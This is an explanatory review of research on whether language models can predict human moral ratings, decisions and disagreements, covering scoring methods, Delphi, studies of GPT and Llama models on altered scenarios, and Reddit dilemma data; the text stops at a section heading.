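# Predicting human moral judgements and decisions with AI models, and whether models show human cognitive biases

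## What is being predicted, and how success is measured

A language model is a program that continues text, trained on an enormous body of human writing. Because much of that writing contains moral opinion, researchers test whether models can predict how people will judge an act (a moral judgement, such as a rating of how wrong it was) or which option people will pick in a dilemma (a moral decision). Social scientists are interested in these predictions because a model costs far less than a panel of respondents. Researchers also run psychology experiments on the models to find out whether they make the same systematic errors as people, which matters to anyone who takes advice from a chatbot.

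### One dilemma, three targets

In the Footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander could push a large man off a bridge and into its path. His body would stop the trolley, but he would die. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 website visitors what the bystander should do. Averaged across countries, 51% chose the push. In a variant called Switch, the bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker, and 81% chose to divert it.

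A researcher could ask a model to predict three things about Footbridge: the average answer, the spread of answers, or one particular person's answer. On a yes-or-no question, the average also gives the spread, since if 51% are for pushing, 49% are against. On a scale, different spreads can have the same average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". An average of 4 on that scale could mean that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7. A model that always answers 4 would get the average right in both cases but miss the split in the second.

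A model can come close to the average human answer to a question, called the *item average* here, while giving nearly the same answer every time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, describes a model whose answers to a statement about disliking change averaged 1.99 on a five-point scale, close to the item average of 2.07. The model answered 2 in 552 of 560 draws. Model answers have a *compressed spread* when they vary less than those of the people they stand for.

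A model can correctly predict the average and spread of people's answers and still be wrong about individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) illustrate this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by taking one prediction per person for a question and randomly reassigning the predictions among the same people. The average and spread stay exactly the same, but the predictions now belong to the wrong people. A model that predicted every individual correctly, however, would also get the average and spread right. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use model predictions in place of people, and 35 of them tested only the average, which is the easiest target.

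When a population splits evenly on a question like Footbridge, each person may still have a firm view that a model could predict. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, cite The Dress, a photograph whose colours divide viewers even though each viewer is quite sure of what they see. Moral choices can show the same pattern. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. For one pair of patients, responses split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet a typical respondent chose the same patient 86.4% of the time.

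### How a language model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

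There are therefore several ways to get an answer to Footbridge from the same model. Suppose that, where the answer should come, the model puts probability 0.54 on "yes", 0.36 on "no" and 0.10 on everything else. Taking the most probable token gives "yes" every time, while drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities gives a mixture of answers. Researchers can also skip the text and divide 0.54 by 0.54 + 0.36, which gives a predicted 60% for "yes". Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) read predictions of human choices this way in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Researchers can also ask the model to write down what percentage of people would say yes.

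These methods can disagree substantially. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict the opinions of particular national groups. On 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability. The written percentages were closer to the distribution of human opinion, while the token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister and colleagues (2024) also reported that models describe a distribution of opinion more accurately than they reproduce it by sampling. A claim that a model "predicts 60%" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain that number.

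There are three main ways to make a model predict people's responses. Asking it directly takes the least effort, and researchers do this in one of two ways. They may give the model the dilemma as they would give it to a respondent and treat its reply as a stand-in for a human one, or they may ask it what most people would reply. A model can answer these two questions differently.

A *persona prompt* adds a description of a person or group and asks the model to answer as them. The description might be one line (a 34-year-old nurse, religious, lives in Leeds) or the full record of someone's earlier survey answers. It is extra input text that shifts the probabilities of what comes next without changing the model itself. Persona prompts are also a more sensible way to estimate the spread of people's answers than asking one question repeatedly, since a researcher can run one prompt per person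 and pool the results. Ying and colleagues favour this approach because random draws from a single prompt may lack the consistency that a real person's answers have from question to question.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model. Researchers continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here questions paired with human answers, and adjust its internal numbers to make those answers more probable. They then have to test it on *held-out data*, meaning answers kept out of training, and their choice of what to hold out determines what the test measures. Holding out some of Marta's answers tests whether the model can fill gaps in her record, while holding out entire studies is a much harder test because the model has to predict answers to questions that nobody in the training data answered.

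Developers have already fine-tuned nearly every chatbot once. A *base model* only continues text. *Instruction tuning* trains it to follow requests, and developers usually then train it to give replies that human raters approve of. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this last step can make models worse at predicting what people do. People bluff and retaliate in ways that raters would not endorse, so a model trained on approval may shift towards predicting how people should act rather than how they do.

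### Correlation, error, accuracy and the ceiling

Five acts with invented ratings can show how the usual scores work. The ratings run from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (as wrong as possible).

| Act | Item average | Model A | Model B | Marta, week 1 | Marta, week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling a white lie about a gift | 20 | 52 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Jumping a queue | 30 | 60 | 25 | 55 | 45 |
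| Missing a promised dinner | 40 | 71 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 60 | 88 | 55 | 85 | 85 |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | 70 | 99 | 65 | 60 | 70 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average gap between prediction and answer, regardless of sign. Model A's predictions differ from the item averages by 32, 30, 31, 28 and 29 points, so its mean absolute error is 30. Model B's is 6.

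*Correlation*, written r, measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie on a falling line. With h for the human ratings, m for the model's, and a bar for the average of a column:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The formula subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread, so r doesn't change if you add 30 points to every prediction or squeeze them all towards the middle by the same factor. Model A scores r = 0.999, although it rates a white lie as moderately serious and rates a missed dinner as worse than people rate pushing a man to his death. Model B scores only 0.95, because it rates the white lie as worse than queue-jumping. Model A is therefore better for putting the acts in the right order, but unsuitable for predicting how strongly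 people condemn them.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, report a case in which a high correlation hid a failure. They compared human and model ratings of a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Character ratings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correlated with the human ones at 0.92, which is easy to reach with only four averages to correlate. Yet the model rated silence and going to the press almost identically (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale).

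*Accuracy* is the share of answers a predictor gets exactly right, which suits questions with a few fixed options. If any rating above 50 counts as "wrong", Model A judges all five acts wrong while people judge only two wrong, so its accuracy is 40%. Model B's is 100%. Accuracy requires an answer key, and in moral tests the key may not reflect people's judgements. Ying and colleagues had people answer questions from nine benchmarks whose makers had supplied a single correct label for each question. On the moral permissibility questions, people agreed with the label in 72% of trials, so a model that matched every label would have mispredicted people's answers in the other 28%.

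A forecast can also score well on Marta's answers without using any information about her. Using the item averages to predict her answers in week 2 gives r = 0.90, a mean absolute error of 11 and an accuracy of 100%, mostly because almost anyone rates the push as worse than the white lie. Ahn and colleagues address this by computing the correlation separately for each question, across people, to see whether those with higher predictions give higher ratings. Item averages get no credit on this test because they are the same for everyone.

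How well a model matches the spread of human answers is scored separately, often by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 51% of people choose "push" in Footbridge and 49% don't, a model that answers "push" every time matches the majority, but its distance is half of 0.49 + 0.49, or 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, reports averages and distributions separately for similar reasons. On its text tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a squared correlation of 0.55 with human averages, compared with a human reference score of 0.93. Its divergence from the human distributions was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the human reference and 0.28 for random answers.

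Human reference scores are less than perfect partly because people change their answers. Marta's rating of queue-jumping crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about Footbridge again after six to eight days, 48% changed their rating and 10% crossed the midpoint. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72. The *test–retest ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach given such changes.

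An ideal predictor would predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do, because the earlier answers contain noise too. Suppose a rating consists of a stable part plus random noise, with fresh noise of the same size on each occasion. The correlation between ratings on two occasions then equals the share of the variation that is stable, which is also the highest *squared* correlation a predictor can reach. For Footbridge that share is 0.72, so the ceiling for r is about 0.85. Similarly, someone who independently picks patient A nine times out of ten will agree with their own earlier choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a predictor that always names patient A will be right 90% of the time. Some papers divide a model's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves, so the result can in principle exceed 100%.

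In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) distinguish noise, meaning changes of answer that come from fatigue or wandering attention, from changes that come from thinking again. A good enough predictor might foresee some of the second kind, and it isn't obvious which of Marta's two answers it should try to predict.

### Cognitive bias and the paired question

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic shift in judgement caused by a feature that should not affect the answer. The standard test is to pose the same question in two versions that differ only in that feature. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with anchoring, where a judgement shifts towards a number that happened to be mentioned. A model plays a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service,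 in steps from 0% to 100%. In the control version, the model is asked only for the share. In the treatment version, it is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the model picks 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment, the measured effect is the 20-point gap. The control is needed because 70% may be a sensible share even without anchoring.

One pair is weak evidence, because model answers also wobble with harmless changes of wording. Malberg and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios with five variants of each. For questions with fixed options, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives a simple score: the share of treatment answers that pick the option the bias favours, minus the share of control answers that do. If those shares are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is +0.2. Zero means no systematic difference.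 A score reliably below zero is a *reversed bias*, a shift in the direction opposite to the one people show. (An average near zero can also come from large shifts that cancel out, so the individual pairs are worth a look.)

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more strictly, counting only deviations from a computable correct answer. This works for probability and logic but not for Footbridge. A paired question can reveal bias there without anyone knowing whether the bystander should push, provided that both versions deserve the same answer.

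Whether a difference counts as a bias depends on which features "should not matter", and people can disagree about that. Switch and Footbridge both trade one life for five, but endorsement of the trade drops from 81% in Switch to 51% in Footbridge. That 30-point gap is a bias if only the number of deaths counts, but good moral sense if it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley. Even the budget anchor could be relevant, since a colleague who mentions 87% may know something. The most convincing pairs change a feature that hardly anyone would defend as a reason.

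### Simulators and advisers

Whether a bias counts as a fault in a model depends on what the model is for. A model that simulates survey respondents should drift towards an anchor as they do, or its forecasts will be too rational. But a model that advises on a budget should recommend the same figure whether or not someone has mentioned 87%. Ying and colleagues argue that human-like answers matter most for subjective questions such as moral permissibility, while copying human mistakes could do harm in tasks such as theorem proving. Moral advice is hard to place in this scheme because it has no answer key, yet advice that changes with the phrasing of the question is bad on almost any moral view.

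A single model could in principle avoid a bias and still predict it in people. It would disregard the 87% anchor when asked what to spend, but raise its estimate when asked what a typical manager would spend after hearing that figure. Predicting a bias and showing it therefore need separate tests. Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction for games, where theoretically optimal choices predict real players poorly because players regularly depart from the optimum.

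In practice, a model's predictions of what people would choose can affect its own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, then offered them a series of gambles. The stronger the loss aversion reported in the abstract, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, even though the text described it as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the only information is a report on how people gamble, predicting what people would choose is a fairly reasonable response.

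## Average moral ratings: from Delphi to GPT-4o

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a program called Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in an act and received a short moral judgement. Delphi judged "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi as a first step towards teaching machines an everyday moral sense. The site eventually received more than four million queries.

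### A model trained on 1.7 million judgements

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets and converted everything into questions and answers (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about ordinary life, supplied 1.5 million of the judgements. Another 144,000 came from Moral Stories, in which crowdworkers wrote short narratives containing a moral and an immoral act. Smaller sets dealt with social prejudice (28,000) and unambiguous moral situations (21,000).

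They then fine-tuned UNICORN, a model already trained on common-sense questions, on this material. The earlier training helps because many moral judgements depend on knowing how the world works. For example, you have to know about live wires to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

On held-out judgements from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 60.2% and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Part of Delphi's lead probably came from training on how these crowdworkers label things. When the researchers put some labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rose to 82.8%, higher than GPT-4 without examples. Much of the test was also easy. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples (at most about 1,700), and the remaining data added about six points.

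Delphi's website was a harder test because visitors chose the questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Some visitors easily obtained racist and sexist answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. The researchers had also noticed that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

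Other language models had the same problem as Delphi. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on models that had scored above people on ethics datasets. The researchers could reverse these models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing anything morally important.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They pointed out that many of Delphi's judgements aren't moral ones. Drinking soy milk when you have a soy allergy, for example, is unwise but not unethical. The people who supplied the data were not representative of humanity. More fundamentally, Talat and colleagues hold that an average of opinions cannot substitute for ethics, which people work out by arguing with one another and dissenting from what most people currently think. They also rejected the claim that Delphi is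 purely "descriptive", because telling someone that an act is wrong sets a norm, whatever the system's makers intended.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness, and they describe it as predicting the judgements of US participants. They say that releasing the data does not necessarily mean endorsing the judgements in it. On soy milk, they side with moral psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. To address the prejudices that crowdworkers share, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for moral principles in the pattern of people's judgements and later held that principles must also correct those judgements. They therefore propose that a future system combine a model like Delphi with explicit rules imposed from above.

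This is a good answer if Delphi is a predictor, because a record of what American crowdworkers think can include their views on etiquette and allergies. It is a much weaker answer for a public website where people ask whether something is wrong, and the paper still describes a need to teach AI systems from "moral textbooks".

### GPT-3.5 and the 0.95 correlation

In 2023, Danica Dillion and three co-authors reported that a general-purpose model could apparently predict average moral ratings without the special training set Delphi needed. Their paper, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios from published psychology studies with the average human ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95.

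Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) summarise this result fairly in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* before criticising it. The correlation held across age groups and genders. Dillion and her co-authors took this to mean that models could help test hypotheses, try out scenarios and make preliminary predictions. They also cautioned that models may be insensitive to culture, that they average over differences between individuals, and that they make things up.

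A correlation of 0.95 is high for psychology, but as Model A's invented ratings showed, a correlation doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the answers. This was Matthew Grizzard and colleagues' main criticism in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, published in *Scientific Reports*. They compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4o.

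The correlations were high again. But ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations, according to *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a summary by Grizzard's own university, Ohio State. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

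Some of this clumping is unsurprising, because an average over many people can fall on any decimal, while a single reply will usually be a round number. It still matters to a researcher who wants to know which of two bad acts people consider worse, because the model often gives both the same score, and rescaling can't separate them. The stretching towards the ends of the scale is easier to correct, at least in principle, since a researcher with some human ratings can estimate the stretch and shrink the predictions accordingly.

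### Why the ratings are too extreme

GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, shows the same stretching in data published by Schröder and colleagues. They had people rate 30 scenarios from the 2023 study on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.99. But its rating was more extreme than the human average for 29 of the 30 scenarios, and the average gap, calculated from their table, was 0.9 points.

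One of the acts was executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops. People's average rating was −2.49, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 2.37, so a fair number of them must have been far more lenient than others. GPT-4o-mini answered −4 all ten times. Plausibly, a model asked for a rating answers as a single person with a firm view would. The human average also includes dissenters, who pull it towards the middle.

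If that is right, researchers could do better by asking models about the population. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to do this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open Chinese model. The study used 144 scenarios that 727 Americans had rated. As a baseline, the researchers asked for a single rating 500 times and treated the replies as 500 respondents. In one alternative, the model stated what share of people would choose each point on the nine-point scale. In another, it estimated the average and standard deviation, and the researchers drew a bell curve from these, cut off at the ends of the scale. They also tried blending the stated shares with the bell curve.

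The direct estimates generally came closer to the human distribution than the 500 replies did, but the best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with stated shares, alone or in the blend. GPT-3.5 was poor at stating shares and did better with the bell curve, while Qwen produced usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. None of the models was especially good at predicting which scenarios people would disagree about. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the actual values at 0.53, and GPT-3.5's at 0.32.

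The paper is less convincing on extreme ratings. Dillion and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen had no significant bias upwards or downwards, and suggest that newer models may no longer have the problem that Grizzard found. But this test can fail to detect extreme ratings. If a model rated every good act a point too high and every bad act a point too low, and there were equal numbers of each, its errors would average out to zero.

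The size of the errors is more informative. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models, at 0.97, but its root-mean-square error (an average that gives large misses extra weight) was 1.0 point, while Qwen's error was about 0.75. When the researchers repeatedly split the human sample in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on average. So the model that best predicted the order of the acts was again not the best at predicting how good or bad people thought they were. Both models' errors were also larger than sampling noise would explain.

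### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues also suspected that models respond to familiar strings of words. If so, a model should treat similar text similarly even when the meaning is different. To test this, they altered each of their 30 scenarios by a few words, sometimes by a single letter. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him".

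They recruited 400 Americans online, dropped those who failed an attention check, and randomly gave the remaining 374 either the original scenarios or the altered ones. The models got the same instructions as the people, including a warning that some behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake. The models also got a few example scenarios with ratings, as in the 2023 study. The table shows five of the pairs, with the average rating before and after the change.

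| Original act | Altered version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
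| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win as almost maximally unethical. Its rating of setting traps did change when the scenario involved rats, but it still rated the traps as unethical, while people approved of them.

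Across all 30 pairs, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, more than any model's did. Besides the two GPT models, Schröder and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, altered wording | Average movement |
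| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The models also differed in which changes they reacted to. GPT-3.5-Turbo's and GPT-4o-mini's ratings both changed little, but on different scenarios. Llama and Centaur behaved much alike, so Centaur's extra training on human choices seems to have made no difference here. The evidence that these two differ from people is weaker. The correlation between original and altered ratings was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, but neither model's difference from people was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a second analysis, however, separate lines for people and each model predicted altered ratings from original ones significantly better than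 a single shared line.

Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the altered scenarios are nonsense. Besides the tree and the kitten, one scenario has someone closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. If people find a sentence hard to make sense of, their average rating of it is a poor target for prediction. New participants rated how confusing each scenario was, and the altered ones averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about the altered scenarios.

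They then wrote their own altered versions of 72 of the 2023 scenarios, changing things like the harm done, the agent's intention or the vulnerability of the victim. These had a confusion rating of only 1.58. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions, a little below the 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, and the models' errors were not significantly larger.

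Much of the disagreement between the tests depends on an adjustment that Dillion and colleagues made to the results on Schröder's scenarios. Averaged over their four models, the error was 1.08 points larger on the altered versions than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for this last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08. With only 30 pairs, the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original.

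The adjustment for disagreement may also remove too much. Changing a plainly good act into a debatable one should make people disagree, and a model that fails to register the change has failed at what is being tested. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule out this overcorrection.

Confusion doesn't explain everything in the table either. The sentences about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners and running a marathon are easy to understand. People disagreed widely about both, and some may have skimmed the marathon sentence and mistaken it for the one about cheating. Even so, their average rating for each was on the right side of neutral, and GPT-4o-mini's wasn't.

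The new scenarios show that models can handle altered meaning when the sentence makes sense. But they test Schröder's idea less directly, because Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words so that their scenarios would resemble the originals but differ in meaning. Scenarios that are as clear as Dillion's and as close to the originals as Schröder's would be useful.

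### Were the scenarios memorised, or just easy?

The scenarios in the 2023 study came from published papers, so GPT-3.5's training data may well have included them. Schröder and colleagues give this as the reason for the high correlation. The same worry applies to other tests of this kind. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios.

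It is more plausible that models have memorised wording and the approval or disapproval that usually goes with it than that they have stored the human ratings themselves. That would explain why GPT-4o-mini kept condemning the marathon runner. A model reproducing published averages would not be off on 52 of 60 situations or exaggerate 29 of 30 ratings in the same way.

Familiarity with the scenarios cannot fully explain the correlations, which stayed around 0.9 on scenarios that Dillion and colleagues wrote themselves. But those were variations on old ones, so a model could still have benefited from recognising the material. Kilov and colleagues tested models on both published and entirely new vignettes (short descriptions of a moral situation). In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers by six models with answers by non-expert humans on 12 published vignettes, and no model did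 significantly worse than the humans on any question. In the second, which used the new vignettes, several models did significantly worse than humans at picking out what was morally relevant. However, the new vignettes also buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, so either the novelty or the added details could have caused the drop.

The other explanation for a correlation of 0.95 is that the scenarios were easy. Of Schröder's 30 original scenarios, 16 are good acts with an average human rating of 2.4 or higher, and the other 14 are bad acts with an average of −1.96 or lower. A calculation from the published averages shows that rating every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would give a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings, as high as the best of the four models achieved.

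A correlation of 0.99 on these items shows little more than that a model can separate clearly good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from clearly bad ones, such as shaking a baby. Agreement was much weaker within each group. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.56 among the 14 bad acts and at −0.09, essentially no relation, among the 16 good acts. These figures are rough, because each group has few acts and their average ratings lie close together, but they fit with Grizzard's finding that models give identical scores to situations that people tell apart.

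People rated 28 of the 30 altered scenarios within two points of neutral, so the wide gap between good and bad acts had gone. The average human ratings would therefore have been harder to predict even for a model that wasn't influenced by the original wording. The fall in correlation from 0.99 to 0.53 reflects both the loss of this easy contrast and GPT-4o-mini's failure to adjust its ratings, and the correlation alone can't separate the two. The average change in ratings does isolate the second problem, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved by 0.42 points when people's moved by 2.20, which is a failure however easy or hard the items are.

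Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B predict average answers to 36 contested questions about family and gender roles from an international survey. The answers were published in August 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data. Pooled over 32 countries, predicted and actual averages correlated at 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for Llama. A drop would be expected whether the earlier, higher correlations came from memorisation or from easy questions, since these answers were new and the questions had no obvious right answer. The errors weren't especially large, about half a point, which suggests that the models' estimates were reasonable and that the correlations were lower because the real averages were closer together.

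The easiness of the scenarios seems to explain most of the original 0.95 correlation. It accounts for the entire correlation on the 30 scenarios that have ratings available for each act. A predictor that only separates good acts from bad might do less well on the full set of 464, which may well contain more moderately wrong acts, and on Grizzard's 60 situations, which included neutral ones. Memorised wording seems to matter mainly when someone changes a scenario's meaning but leaves the words largely the same.

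### What a pilot study needs

Defenders of the method are less troubled by these problems than one might expect because they mainly recommend it for pilot studies, which are small trial runs before the real experiment. A psychologist with 200 draft scenarios may want to discard the ones that nobody will find wrong and check that the rest range from mild to severe, and a rough average is enough for that. If the model misjudges a scenario, the human participants' ratings in the main experiment will reveal it.

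Models may also be able to spot badly written scenarios, a practical use that doesn't depend on their sharing anyone's moral views. Dillion and colleagues asked three models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. GPT-5's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

Schröder and colleagues also accept using models for pilot testing, as well as for brainstorming and refining materials. They object to models supplying a study's main data, because nobody could then check the results. They also cite an argument that checking the model against human answers defeats the purpose, since the researcher could just use those answers. Pilot testing avoids this problem because the researcher will collect human answers anyway.

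But some pilot studies need more precise averages than others. Sorting scenarios into mild and severe takes little precision. Choosing two acts that people consider equally wrong, so that an experiment can vary something else, takes much more, and a model that gives only nine different scores to 60 situations will suggest many false matches. Forecasting whether an experiment will find an effect is hardest, because psychologists often compare two versions of a scenario that differ by a word or two, and the older models did worst on such pairs. GPT-4o-mini would have forecast a difference of 0.05 points between the ratings for wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners, while people's average ratings differed by almost four points.

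## Whether models match people's disagreements and reasons

Nearly everyone approves of rescuing a kitten, but people usually want moral advice about harder cases. A useful prediction for those cases includes how many people take each side, and possibly why.

### Thirty-two verdicts per dilemma

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict from their own lives, and readers reply with a verdict and usually a reason. One narrator could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but refused, because there were two children to think of. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from such posts. It keeps the whole distribution of verdicts, whereas earlier work often kept only the majority or most popular verdict.

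The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Models train on a lot of Reddit text and tend to side with the narrator, so they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post neutrally, without the forum's jargon. They asked it three times whether each retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma.

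They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts and compared the two shares:

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model replies answering "acceptable"|

If 18 of 32 readers (56%) accept the refusal to pay and the model accepts it all 32 times, Δ is 0.44. With only two options, Δ equals the total variation distance.

The GPT models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) had an average error (Δ) of about 0.25, and the Claude models (from the 3 and 3.5 generations) about 0.28. All did well when at least 90% of readers agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the GPT models' average error rose to 0.34 because they often gave the same verdict nearly every time. That verdict was usually "acceptable", according to the preprint by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025).

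An average error of 0.25 is about what a program would get by predicting an even split every time, because the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at every level of agreement from 50% to 100%. Such a program would be badly wrong on the clear cases and nearly right on the divided ones. The GPT models correctly predicted which way the clear cases went, but their overconfidence on the rest cancelled out that advantage.

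Persona prompts didn't fix this. Telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender gave 0.29, and using profiles inferred from the commenters' posting histories gave 0.27.

One weakness of the design is that the readers judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings. Russo and colleagues checked that people who read either version gave much the same answers about the facts (86–92% agreement), but they didn't collect new verdicts on the retellings. Narration can greatly affect models' verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) changed only the point of view in 2,939 posts from the same forum, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed their verdicts 24.3% of the time. Small edits, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking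 the same question again would. If people respond to narration too, some of the measured gap comes from the retelling.

### Asking several models

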